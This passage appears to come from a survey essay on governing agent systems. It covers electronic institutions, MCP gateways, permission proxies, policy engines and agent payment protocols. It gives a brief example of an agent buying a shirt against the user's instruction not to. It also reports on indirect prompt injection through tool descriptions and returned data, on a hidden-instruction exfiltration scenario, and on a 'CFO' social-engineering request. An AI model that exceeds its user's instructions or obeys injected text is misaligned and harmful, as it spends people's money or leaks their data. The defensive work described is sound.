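However, this fast arrangement puts each controller on a machine that belongs to the agent's owner. Minsky and Ungureanu were mainly concerned with bugs and with agents that don't know the law. To guard against deliberate cheating, they recommend controllers run by a trusted authority elsewhere on the internet. These controllers must sign their messages, and the calculated overhead rises to about 200%, twice that of a central coordinator.

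Controllers also attach a hash of the law, a short fingerprint of its text, to each message they forward. The receiving controller rejects the message if the hash doesn't match that of its own law. This lets two agents that don't know each other confirm that they are operating under the same law, as long as both controllers are genuine. An altered controller could presumably attach the right hash and ignore the law.

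The design works best for rules that concern one agent at a time. A controller can check whether its client has any budget left, but not whether an offer is the lowest in the auction, because that depends on what everyone else has offered. For such rules, the law can require all messages to go through a coordinating agent, which acts much like a scene manager. The controllers are still useful, since they can limit how often each trader writes to the coordinator.

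| Arrangement | Messages for 20 addressees (derived) | Main gain | Whom participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMELI on a server | At least 45 | One component decides the order of bids | The operator of the server |
| PeerFlow | At least 45, some with several hops | No server to pay for | The owners of the computers that run the managers |
| Law-governed interaction, local controllers | 41 | Little delay and no central bottleneck | Every other participant, not to tamper with its controller |
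| Law-governed interaction, remote controllers | 41 | Participants cannot easily tamper | The authority that runs or certifies the controllers |

For an auction among competitors, a server run by a party they all accept still seems the best of these options. Local controllers are more attractive for simple limits on each agent, such as budgets, especially if the participants are careless rather than dishonest.

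### Gateways and permission layers

Language-model agents need similar software to check their calls while they run. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that MCP's description of a tool does not guarantee that a particular call is authorised or safe.

An MCP gateway is the most common place for such checks. It sits between a company's agents and all the MCP servers they use, so the agents have a single address to connect to. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, compared seven gateways. Four of them, including the Agentic AI Foundation's agentgateway, show the agent a complete list of tools. The other three make the agent look for the tools it needs. The researchers added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to see how each design coped. These are the averages with GPT-5.4:

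| | Complete list | Agent looks for tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no added tools | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Tasks completed, 1,500 added tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Time per task, no added tools | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| Time per task, 1,500 added tools | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Tokens per turn, no added tools | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per turn, 1,500 added tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded, no added tools | 47.2% | 30.9% |

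The differences in completed tasks are too small to mean much, since the researchers ran each of the 150 ordinary tasks only once. The large differences in time and tokens arise because a complete list gives the model every tool's description at every turn.

In an indirect attack, the malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool's description or through data that a tool returns. Making the agent search for tools helped only against malicious descriptions, because this type of gateway controls which tools the agent sees but not what they return. Bifrost, which did best, shortens tool descriptions to save tokens, and this happened to cut out the malicious text. With the weaker GPT-5.1, a gateway called Enkrypt had a very low attack rate, but the agent also failed more than three quarters of its ordinary tasks. Zheng and colleagues compared gateways only with each other, so their results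 don't show how much safer a gateway makes an agent.

A permission layer makes a narrower check. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a proxy that reads an agent's role from a signed token and removes every tool outside that role from the tool list. It checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, in case the model invents a tool name or picks one up from malicious text. This is roughly how a scene checks roles, except that the proxy doesn't take a scene's state into account.

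Uppala tested it with 200 requests designed to get an agent to use a forbidden tool. In one, a user tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and demands an urgent refund. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a forbidden tool in 4% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. With the proxy, the rate was zero for all three.

The proxy's design guarantees the zero, and the other figures are probably too high because the test forced the models to call some tool every time. Uppala also ran 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy and allowed the models to make no call. With the prompt alone, Claude Haiku made no call in 99% of them, but Llama did so in only 13%. The case for the proxy therefore depends a lot on the model. The proxy did little to slow or obstruct the agent, though. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds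 to produce a tool list on a single test machine, and it refused no call that the agent had permission to make.

### Policy engines that remember

A role check treats each call separately. Some newer policy engines also take past events into account, as AMELI did. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes one called FORGE, which sits outside the agent. It records messages, tool calls and results, and tracks which of them may have influenced others.

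Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary back. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file, and tries to email someone outside the company. A rule that looked only at the email tool could not distinguish this from ordinary mail. FORGE blocks it with a rule that reads, in its logic language Datalog:

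Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

Action *a* is forbidden if it sends something outside and depends on both an untrusted source and confidential data. Dependence carries over from one event to the next, so passing the data through a second agent would not get around the rule.

According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), an earlier version of FORGE, called PCAS, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the runs it monitored.

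Rules that depend on a session's history can also block legitimate work. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested several controls on file copies and messages. Two that took the session's history into account stopped confidential data from leaking, but they also refused a permitted copy to a private destination, and they refused an unrelated note because the agent had read something confidential earlier. Such errors are hard to avoid entirely with a language model because nobody can see which parts of its reading influenced a given message, so a cautious monitor has to treat all of it as a possible influence.

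Other engines check an agent's individual actions against rules, and these checks are fast. *AgentSpec* (2025) reports an average of 2.8 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions in its rules for coding agents, whose runs took about 25 seconds. *AgentWall* (2026), which guards the files and commands on a user's computer, averaged 0.2 milliseconds per decision. It gave one wrong verdict in testing, when it blocked the deletion of a temporary folder instead of asking the user, but there were far too few tests to establish an error rate.

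These figures leave out what happens after a refusal. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) measured whole conversations in which an agent served airline and shop customers. An ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without restrictions, 409 seconds with AgentSpec (23% longer), and 480 seconds with Agent-C, the system the paper introduces (44% longer). At 2.8 milliseconds per check, AgentSpec would have to run about 27,000 checks to add 76 seconds, so most of the delay presumably comes from the model, which has to read the refusal and try something else. A designer who wants a fast system should probably worry less about the checker's speed than about how often it refuses a message and whether the refusal includes a reason.

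### Whose checker it is

A governor belonged to the institution, whereas a gateway or policy engine normally belongs to the company that runs the agent. Most of these products are meant to protect a company from its own agent's mistakes, and for that purpose the difference matters little. It matters much more when two companies' agents trade over A2A. Each company's gateway, if it has one, applies that company's own policy, which doesn't have to cover the terms of the sale.

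Law-governed interaction addressed this with a fingerprint of the law, which two certified controllers could check. A required A2A extension gives weaker assurance than that check. Xiong and colleagues add that the opacity of A2A agents makes it harder to verify what they did or to decide who is liable. Gateways could probably adopt something like Minsky's fingerprints without much technical difficulty, but the companies would first have to do the institutional work of agreeing on common rules and on who certifies the gateways.

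### Acts that bypass the checker

All these systems, old and new, control only what passes through them. AMELI could reject BIGWire's demand, but it could not stop two buyers from fixing a price by telephone. FORGE's guarantees hold only if every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect. Uppala's proxy offers no protection if an agent delegates a task to another agent with broader permissions. Even a perfect gateway is of limited use if the agent also has a browser or a command line it does not cover.

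One response is to control every message in the system. Minsky tried this in 1991 with a law for an entire distributed system, which he and Ungureanu later called impractical and never fully implemented. They used voluntary groups instead. Minsky (2014), in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, returned to the larger aim with a framework that controls messages among a system's components and between those components and their environment. A company can do this for its own agents by blocking every other route for messages, but nobody can do it for agents from many companies on the open internet.

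The alternative is to give agents a reason to take the controlled route. Minsky and Ungureanu point out that joining a group is voluntary, but if a database accepts queries only under the group's law, anyone who wants the data has to follow that law. The auction house in Blanes had a similar hold over its buyers because it had the fish they wanted to buy.

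## Tying institutional acts to the real world

A checker can confirm that a bid came from the right agent at the right moment, but the bid is only a message. For it to lead to a sale, someone has to hand over the fish and the buyer has to pay. Electronic institutions relied on arrangements outside the software for this, and agents that shop with real money now need similar ones.

### When a message counts as an act

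The usual account of these arrangements also comes from John Searle. A constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in C", where X is a plain fact, Y is the status people give it, and C is the context in which they do so. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, give the example of a piece of paper that counts as money in a bank. Similarly, calling out "mine" counts as a binding bid at the Blanes auction but not in a bar across the street.

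In *Fencing the Open Fields*, a 2006 paper on building institutions for real use, Noriega uses a criminal trial to illustrate how institutional acts can affect the real world. A trial consists only of people making statements, but a valid sequence of statements can lead to an execution because a constitutive rule connects the death sentence to the prisoner's actual death. An electronic institution also consists only of messages, so it needs such a rule for every message that should have an effect outside the institution.

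In most formal models, the status Y is only a label, so an agent with the goal "have a book" cannot work out that it should perform an action that counts as "payment" unless its programmer happened to use the shop's vocabulary. Cunha and colleagues therefore add a description of what each status is for. A language model can already infer what paying is for, so this problem has mostly gone away. But it cannot tell from the word "payment" whether the shop, the bank and a court would also treat its message as one.

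### Two kinds of grounding

Noriega calls an institution's connection to the real world "grounding" and divides it into two parts. One makes the institution legitimate through a law, a public charter or a contract among the participants. The other keeps the terms used inside the institution matched to things outside it.

A fish auction needs both. Noriega, in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, a later paper for lawyers, gives examples of matching: the labels on the boxes, the way buyers identify themselves, their credit lines, and the delivery of the fish. Legitimacy covers questions that no label can settle, such as whether ownership of the fish really passes to the buyer and whether the buyer may draw on the credit line. (The later paper uses "grounding" only for the matching and calls the rest "enabling conventions".)

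Either part can fail while the other works. If a worker mislabels a box, the sale is valid but the buyer gets the wrong fish. If the auction house had no right to sell the fish, the buyer does not become its owner, even if the labels are correct. AMELI could not detect either failure because it handled only messages.

### Three institutions compared

Noriega's 2006 paper compares three systems. Compranet handled purchasing for the Mexican federal government. MASFIT (Multi-Agent System for Fish Trading) let remote buyers bid in several Catalan fish auctions at once. The third was a framework for running a company's information system as an institution, with a hotel as the example.

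| | Compranet | MASFIT | Hotel framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Procurement law | Contracts | The company's authority over its own staff and systems |
| Who owned the rules | The federal Comptroller's Office | The technology supplier, jointly with the auction houses and the regional government | The company |
| Who was liable | Presumably the supplier and the purchasing agency, under procurement law | Buyers for their agents' bids, auction houses for paying sellers, the technology supplier for malfunctions | Presumably the company; Noriega does not discuss it |
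| What agents did | Nothing essential | All remote bidding | Nearly everything, alongside human staff |
| How strict enforcement was | Fixed deadlines, with much else open to interpretation | Invalid bids impossible, valid bids binding | Strict for outsiders, looser for the company's own agents |

Mexican law required every federal ministry and publicly owned company, including the oil company Pemex, to buy through Compranet. The Comptroller's Office designed a prototype in 1995 and extended the system from 1996 until about 2002. An agency posted a call in a public database, and suppliers paid for the detailed request. They could ask questions about it, and every participating supplier received the answers. Bids stayed secret until the agency awarded the contract, and then the system published only the winning one. The process took one to three months, and a successful appeal could force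 the agency to start again.

The law originally justified the software, but once Compranet was working, officials rewrote the procurement regulations to describe what the system did. For example, the regulations specified what a valid electronic bid was, which is a constitutive rule with the force of law.

Compranet itself ran without software agents, but its designers made sure that agents could perform every step, and some suppliers used them to find calls or study competitors. Since many rules needed interpretation, the system relied on publicity, penalties, the opposing interests of buyers and suppliers, and an authority with the final say. Noriega describes that authority as an independent third party, which somewhat overstates its independence, since the Comptroller's Office belonged to the same federal government as the buyers. Running everything from one office created a single point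 of technical and political failure, but it also made the system easier to introduce in a market prone to corruption.

MASFIT came from AUTEC, a firm that supplied fish markets with office systems and bidding clocks, together with the Catalan government's fisheries office and the markets of three ports. The auctions in the halls were to continue unchanged while remote buyers took part through agents. Users were testing a working version in 2006.

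Two sets of contracts connected the software to the fish trade. A contract between AUTEC and the auction houses made the software the actual regulator of the bidding. Contracts between the houses and the buyers bound the buyers to what their agents did. Each house had to pay the seller for every lot sold. If a buyer defaulted, the house could draw on a credit line or escrow account the buyer had set up on joining. AUTEC promised a level of service and accepted penalties for breakdowns, which an insurance policy might cover.

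With these guarantees in place, the houses could admit any agent a buyer sent. Its bids were binding, even foolish ones, and the houses did not test whether it was competent or honest because the buyer's money covered whatever it might do.

The auction houses also had to give remote buyers a fair chance against people in the hall. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues) reports that the price fell four steps a second, so a remote bid could arrive too late. Each buyer's agent therefore gave its top price to one of the institution's own agents, which ran on the auction house's computers and placed the bid when the price fell to that level. In one monitored run, three buyers' agents ordered bids of €12, €12.50 and €10 for the same lot in Tarragona. The €12.50 order would win unless somebody in the hall bid first.

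The hotel framework, which was still in development, turned each part of the business, such as reservations or check-in, into an institution with its own scenes. A "grounding language" translated the messages in those scenes into database updates, messages to handheld devices, or business procedures. Accepting a booking in a scene would change the hotel's records, but those records could still be wrong about whether the room was free.

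Because the company controlled its own agents, it could let them decide more for themselves. A designer could write down the standard check-in procedure and, for unusual cases, specify only the result. For example, an agent might have to find a room for a guest whose booking was missing, using whatever steps seemed best. Agents from outside had to follow the procedure exactly.

### A supplier on both sides of the market

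AUTEC part-owned the virtual fish market and was in charge of enforcing its rules. It also supplied buyers with ready-made bidding agents. Noriega noticed that this blurred the line between the market and the buyers. Buyers could hardly avoid using AUTEC's agents, since most would have found it difficult to build their own, and without an agent they gained little from the system.

Noriega does not report any abuse, but the Tarragona run shows how a buyer could have gained from knowing the other orders. A buyer prepared to pay €12.50 would do better to wait until the price fell to just above €12, if it knew that no other order was above €12. The market's operator could probably have found this out. An operator that also sells agents could give its customers better information than their rivals had, or tune its agents to details of the market that nobody else knew.

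### Whose agent is it?

A merchant can hold somebody to a purchase only if it knows whose agent placed the order. MASFIT's auction houses registered each human buyer before admitting that buyer's agents.

Under A2A, a vendor may sign its Agent Card, the file that describes its agent. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show which company holds the key, whether the agent has the skills listed on the card, or whether the company will honour what its agent promises.

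Signing is also optional. Google started the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as an extension for A2A and MCP, and the sample merchant and wallet cards in version 0.1 have no signatures. The same document lists as unsolved who should issue the keys and why anyone should trust them. In the meantime, companies keep hand-made lists of the agents, wallets and merchants they accept, which PayPal also describes as a first stage. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, still considered it an open question in September 2026 who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

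*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general solution called identity binding, which links the verified identity of a person or company to one running copy of an agent. The law does not recognise agents as legal entities, so somebody else has to answer for what they do. The link is to a particular copy because the same model serves many users, who may give it quite different tools and instructions. As with a car's number plate, the public need not learn the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action.

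Several of their other proposals would extend to agents in general what the older institutions provided for their own members. Commitment devices would enforce agreements between agents, much as MASFIT's guarantees did. Rollbacks would undo an agent's action, somewhat like an appeal in Compranet, though Chan and colleagues leave open when anyone should be entitled to one. They also propose certificates for an agent's properties, such as the tools it can use, and a system for reporting incidents. Rollbacks would be useful even if few companies adopted them, but an agent's ID is useless unless other parties recognise it.

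Identifying an agent's owner does not establish what that person wanted the agent to do. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using an access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the AI company can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user gave the agent.

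### What a signed mandate proves

AP2 is designed to link institutional acts to the real world through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. In Searle's terms, a signature counts as permission to buy wherever a payment network accepts the protocol.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to give this permission. If the user is present, the agent assembles an order, the merchant signs it, and the user approves the final version on a screen that no language model controls. If the user is away, the user signs an "open" mandate beforehand that limits what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The agent later signs a specific order with its own key.

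The merchant's software then checks the order against the limits, while the wallet provider checks the payment, as does the card network if there is one. Ordinary code must do all these checks, even if a company otherwise uses a language model to handle its messages. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, which should stop it from using one permission for several orders.

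Noriega's questions get mixed answers here. An open project owns the protocol, but each payment network decides who is liable. Version 0.1 lists common failures and the evidence each would leave, as a guide rather than a binding contract. In most of the listed cases, responsibility would fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer. The exception is when the AI agent has made a crucial decision wrongly. This presumably means that the company behind the agent would pay, since the agent itself has no money.

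A user can let an agent choose the goods and complete the purchase while the user is away. Enforcement is strict, but only for the limits in the mandate. The shopping agent also drafts the mandate, and the specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants.

### Flights on the wrong weekend

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. Among other mistakes, the agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend. Suppose the flights cost $1,800 and the agent bought them under AP2 while the family was away. The outcome depends mainly on the signed mandate's terms about dates.

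| Dates in the mandate | What the records show | Who probably bears the $1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| The right weekend | The order broke a limit that the airline's software had to check | The airline, or the company that did the check for it |
| The wrong weekend, because the agent misunderstood and the family did not notice | The order matches what the family signed | The family |
| None, only the budget | The order matches what the family signed | The family, unless another party agrees to pay |

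The last column is a judgement about how a dispute would go, since AP2 provides evidence and the payment network decides the outcome. If the family had been present and approved the final order with the wrong dates, the signed order would count against them in the same way.

The case without dates is the hardest because the airline sold exactly the tickets the agent ordered and the payment was within the limit. According to American Bazaar, Visa will apply essentially its usual test to agents' purchases: whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. A Visa executive added that this might change if both had done their part but something had gone wrong "in the middle", and that Visa was changing the data it collects to prevent this. Better data would help show how the mistake happened, but somebody would still have to decide who pays for it.

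Wagman names five parties who might bear the loss: the user, if the instruction was unclear; the company behind the model that misunderstood it; a merchant whose own agent drove a harder bargain; the platform that decided which offers came first; and the payment provider. No rule currently determines which of them should. The family has already paid, so the loss stays with them by default.

The airline could have prevented the problem by requiring the user to come back and choose, which version 0.1 of AP2 allows when a merchant finds a mandate too vague. But the merchant decides when to do this, and one that asks too often will lose sales.

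The family would have fared no better under MASFIT, where a remote buyer whose agent bought the wrong fish had to pay for it. But those buyers were traders, and a contract had set this rule in advance. They chose their agents' strategies themselves and could test them on past auctions before spending any money. A family that types one sentence into a chatbot has much less control, so it seems unfair to apply the same rule to them.

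Settling liability in advance, as MASFIT did, seems worth copying. Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. In the case of the wrong weekend, that party is probably the company that provides the agent, because it could have made the agent ask about dates before buying anything non-refundable.

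### The schemes in late 2026

OpenAI currently avoids the hardest version of this case by keeping a person involved. Its ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants only if the user approves each purchase. Merchants handle delivery and returns, and the usual card protections apply. Wagman expects the approval step to disappear eventually, because an agent that asks every time does little more than speed up checkout. Demand is already substantial. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's figures for its Muse agent, which show that shopping is its most common use and that the average purchase is more than $200.

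Banks often lack the information that would settle a dispute. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for comment. The framework would give the companies involved in a card payment access to the shopper's authorisation, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

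Another new standard records the terms of sale that an agent accepted and halts riskier choices until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). It might have halted the purchase of the non-refundable fare, provided that somebody had classed such fares as risky.

These schemes overlap, and a signature that counts as permission in one may not count in another. Stripe and Shopify, for example, take part in Visa's protocol for agents but also helped launch a rival, the Personal Agent Protocol, with Sierra, Meta and Walmart (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are trying to make their protocols work together, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026).

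AUTEC's conflict of interest has also returned on a larger scale, now that OpenAI provides both the shopping agent and the wallet. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases for now, but its earlier Instant Checkout charged merchants 4% of each sale, according to Fortune (2026). Wagman warns that when a platform earns money from merchants, its agent has a conflict of interest that the user cannot see, and proposes a duty of loyalty like the one financial regulators impose on brokers and advisers. The companies now writing the protocols have little reason to volunteer for such a duty, or for a share of the losses. MASFIT's owners at least included a regional government and the fish markets, which belonged to the fishermen's guilds, though the buyers had no share.

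## Who writes the rules and how they change

AMELI ran an ISLANDER specification as the designer wrote it, so agents could change the state of an auction but not its rules. If the owner wanted a different rule, somebody had to edit the specification, check it again and start a new institution.

This is tolerable for a fish auction but much less so for a vaccination campaign, which *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) uses as its example. A patient, John, is registered with a clinic in one country but wants his injection near his home in another, and he asks for an early appointment because he looks after a vulnerable relative. The vaccination centre has to collect his records from several sources and decide whether he is eligible. The eligibility policy may change because of a new variant, possibly while the centre is processing his request.

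### A new institution for every order

The ABC4MAS platform (Assembling Business Collaborations for Multi Agent Systems) creates a new institution for each customer order and never changes one that is already running. *An environment to build and track agent-based business collaborations*, by Penya-Alba, Mikhaylov and colleagues, explains the platform's auctions using the example of a bar that needs a gin and lemon cocktail.

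The bar expects gin to cost €4 and lemon €3. In the first auction, one supplier offers a finished cocktail for €9, and another offers to mix one for €1 if the bar provides the ingredients. The second offer should cost €8 in total, so the auctioneer accepts it. In a second auction, a supplier sells gin and lemon together for €5, so the actual total is €6.

An auctioneer could instead collect bids for the whole supply chain and pick the best combination at once, but the calculation becomes impractical for complicated chains. Buying in stages avoids that calculation but relies on estimates. If gin and lemon had turned out to cost more than €8, the bar would have done better to buy the finished cocktail it had turned down.

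The auction service writes the resulting chain as an ISLANDER specification. The auctioneer sets up an organisation of the winning suppliers and launches the institution in AMELI, which tracks who is doing each task, whether the suppliers are keeping their agreements, and whether anything is overdue. When production ends, the platform closes the institution.

So a program can write an institution, at least one that consists mostly of a sequence of tasks. In ABC4MAS, however, suppliers bid only on price and could not negotiate over quality or delivery times. The platform recorded each supplier's performance, but the auctioneer used those records only to exclude poor performers. Once launched, each institution was as fixed as any other, which matters far more for a market that stays open for years than for a single cocktail.

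PeerFlow, the peer-to-peer version of AMELI, let ordinary users write the rules, but it did not give the participants a way to revise them.

### Rules that change while agents are using them

Arcos, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Rosell describe "autonomic" institutions that adjust their own rules. They extend the standard model with explicit goals, a model of the information the institution needs, and a function that changes the rules when performance falls short of the goals. For example, a traffic institution meant to reduce accidents might raise its fines if drivers were ignoring them. In a traffic simulation, researchers found that such an institution could adapt to different populations of agents. But the designer still chooses the goals and the function, without input from the drivers.

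Elinor Ostrom's research suggested giving agents a say in changing the rules they follow. She studied communities that shared a limited resource and found that many managed it well without a private owner or a central authority. She identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. One is that the people affected by the everyday rules take part in changing them.

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules cover matters such as how much water each farmer may take. Collective-choice rules cover how the community chooses its operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may set the collective-choice rules and how. People change the rules at one level while those at the level above stay fixed. Rules at the lower levels are easier to change.

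Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, translated six of the eight principles into the Event Calculus, a logic for working out how events change facts. In one of their examples, agents *a*, *b* and *c* share a resource under a queue rule, and *c* holds the role of head. They change the rule in five steps:

1. *c* opens a ballot on the allocation method.
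2. *a* votes for rationing.
3. *b* votes for rationing.
4. *c* closes the ballot.
5. *c* declares rationing the winner, and this declaration changes the rule.

An agent has the power to vote if the ballot is open, it is a member, and it has not already voted. Changing the allocation rule affects what agents receive when the resource is scarce. If three agents each ask for 50 of 100 available units, the queue rule gives the first two 50 each and the third nothing. If the head instead sets the ration by dividing the supply equally, each gets about 33.

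The head is obliged to declare the result the votes support. In this logic an obligation is separate from a power, so the designer must also give the head the power to declare only the true winner. Otherwise a false declaration would break a rule but still change the allocation method.

The members can use the same procedure to change how they count votes on allocation. But Pitt and colleagues kept the head and the topmost voting method fixed, and did not model constitutional rules.

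### Does voting help an institution last?

Pitt and colleagues tested the principles in a simulation with 100 members, 20 outsiders and a common pool that refilled at varying rates. An institution failed if the pool ran dry or it had no members left. In the easiest setting, every member obeyed the rules and half of the outsiders stole from the pool. They ran each combination 100 times:

| Rules in force | Result |
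|---|---|
| Close watch on outsiders, no allocation method | Every pool ran dry after about 140 steps |
| Loose watch on outsiders, allocation method set from outside | Every pool ran dry after about 140 steps |
| Close watch on outsiders, allocation method set from outside | A fifth of the institutions lasted more than twice as long |
| Close watch on outsiders, members vote on the allocation method | Every institution lasted to the end |

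The improvement in the last row may have come from changing the rule faster rather than from voting. The members voted at every step, whereas the outside manager reviewed the method only once every 50 steps, and both chose in the same way. An outside manager who reviewed it at every step might have done just as well. The simulated members also had little to argue about, since they typically voted for the queue when the pool was more than three-quarters full and for rationing otherwise.

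Voting alone did not sustain the pools once members cheated. When half of the members could take up to 20% more than their allocation, and some took the wrong amount by accident, four fifths of the pools were depleted before step 140 and the rest lasted little more than 300 steps. Pitt and colleagues conclude that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, but scripted agents in one type of environment are limited evidence for so strong a claim.

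Their simulation also had no outside authority that could overrule the members. A real marketplace is subject to the law, whatever its members vote for.

### Checking new rules against higher ones

King's 2016 thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Governing Governance*, formalised two kinds of limit on rule-makers. Higher-level rules can specify what lower-level rules *should* be like, in which case a court can punish the rule-maker or annul the offending rule. Other rules determine which changes the rule-maker *can* make, and a change that fails their conditions never takes effect. Choosing between these limits is much the same as choosing between sanctions and regimentation for traders.

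King's example of the first kind is a system that collects data about sound from people's phones. The operator's rules require users to share their location on request and forbid them to turn off the microphone until they leave the system. Government rules don't allow the operator to require children under 14 to share their location, or to forbid anyone in a private area to turn off the microphone.

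A program finds both conflicts and searches for the repairs that change the consequences of the rules least, so that the operator keeps most of what it wanted. It limits the location duty to users who are not children. It finds several equally small repairs for this conflict, so somebody may still have to choose between them. For the microphone, it lifts the ban when a user enters a private area and restores it when the user leaves. Deleting the ban would have been a shorter edit, but it would have changed the consequences more.

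The second kind of limit is harder to compute, because a rule change can alter the conditions for later changes, or even for earlier ones if it is back-dated. King's main example comes from British tax law. A UK resident belongs to a business partnership in Jersey, and the government changes the tax rule three times, each time with effect from the beginning. In one version of the example, the government can make any change it likes. In the other, a change counts only if it meets this condition, based on the European Convention on Human Rights:

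PaS(P → (PrV(¬tax) → ¬tax))

PaS means "in every past state", and P picks out the states before the new version of the rules came into force. PrV(¬tax) means that the resident owed no tax in that state under the previous version. Together, they mean that the new version must not retroactively make anyone owe tax at a point when they owed none.

| Rule | Owes tax for the first year, no human rights condition | Owes tax for the first year, with the condition |
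|---|---|---|
| Original: residents pay tax on partnerships anywhere | Yes | Yes |
| First change: only UK partnerships count | No | No |
| Second change: all partnerships count again, but nobody acquires a past debt | No | No |
| Third change: back to the original rule | Yes | No, because the original rule does not come back |

With the condition in force, the third change leaves these partnerships with no tax rule. The change consists of two operations, removing the current rule and restoring the original one. The removal passes the check because it creates no debts, but the restoration fails. A designer who copied this check would need to add a requirement that either both operations take effect or neither does.

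The example also simplifies the law, because the article of the Convention that King cites concerns criminal offences, and owing tax is not a crime. It still shows that software can check a ban on back-dated obligations if someone has written both sets of rules formally. King adds that a designer can predict a court's verdict only if both use the same rules, including the unwritten ones about what terms mean. That condition is hard to meet for most real laws.

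Rules about rule changes can also leave an institution unable to change its rules. In a simpler case, Ada and Bertrand can change a rule only if both vote for it and neither is a criminal. They pass a rule that makes anyone found guilty a criminal, and Bertrand is then found guilty. After that, they can't change any rule, including the one that caused the problem. The same could happen in a marketplace that requires a unanimous vote to change its rules and then suspends a member's right to vote.

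### Who controls MCP and A2A

The rules of MCP and A2A are mostly about formats, but someone still has to decide on changes to them. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Xiong and colleagues think it matters more that the foundation brought the protocols into a neutral setting early than how many members it has. They argue that interoperability depends on lasting procedures for versions, conformance and change as well as on message formats.

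When MCP joined the foundation in December 2025, the foundation's board took responsibility for the budget, membership and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers kept control of its technical direction. At the time, anyone could propose a change, but a maintainer had to sponsor it. A group of core maintainers decided whether to accept it, and it became final only once a working implementation existed. A2A started at the Linux Foundation with a technical steering committee from eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce.

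These arrangements only partly satisfy Ostrom's principle of participation. Developers can take part in the discussion, but most of the people and businesses that agents act for have no vote. This is a smaller problem for a message format than for a market's rules, because a format doesn't determine who pays for a late delivery. But a format can still affect other people's institutions. For example, a developer whose marketplace relied on MCP sessions to track a sale has to find a replacement before adopting the July 2026 version.

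### Public standards and law

Public efforts also seem to concentrate on formats and on companies' duties. Since 2025, the World Wide Web Consortium has had a community group on agent protocols, which works on how agents find, identify and communicate with each other. Community groups can publish drafts but not official web standards. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises the internet's basic protocols, a working group on bot authentication is developing a way for websites to verify who operates an automated visitor. This work also concerns message formats, and would help with identity more than with the terms of a sale.

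In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, focused mainly on interoperability, security and identity. The institute's standards are generally voluntary, so companies have to follow them only if a law or contract requires it.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide or use AI systems and on the providers of general-purpose models. For example, a company may have to document its system or arrange for human oversight. The Act has no separate chapter for agents, and it doesn't specify when one agent's offer binds another agent's owner or in what order the agents in an auction may send messages.

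Like MCP and A2A, these efforts do not supply the rules of a particular marketplace or workplace. Kampik and colleagues complained in 2022, before either protocol existed, that agent systems on the web did not yet treat norms and policies as basic building blocks. The formats have improved greatly since then, but a marketplace's owner still has to write its rules.

### Should the owner write the rules?

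There are good reasons to let owners keep writing their own rules. A fish market and a vaccination centre need different deadlines and exceptions, and their owners understand them better than a standards committee would. Another of Ostrom's principles is that rules should fit local conditions. An owner can also correct a bad rule within a day, whereas changing a common standard requires agreement among companies that may be competitors. FIPA's experience with a detailed common language also gives little encouragement for a common standard.

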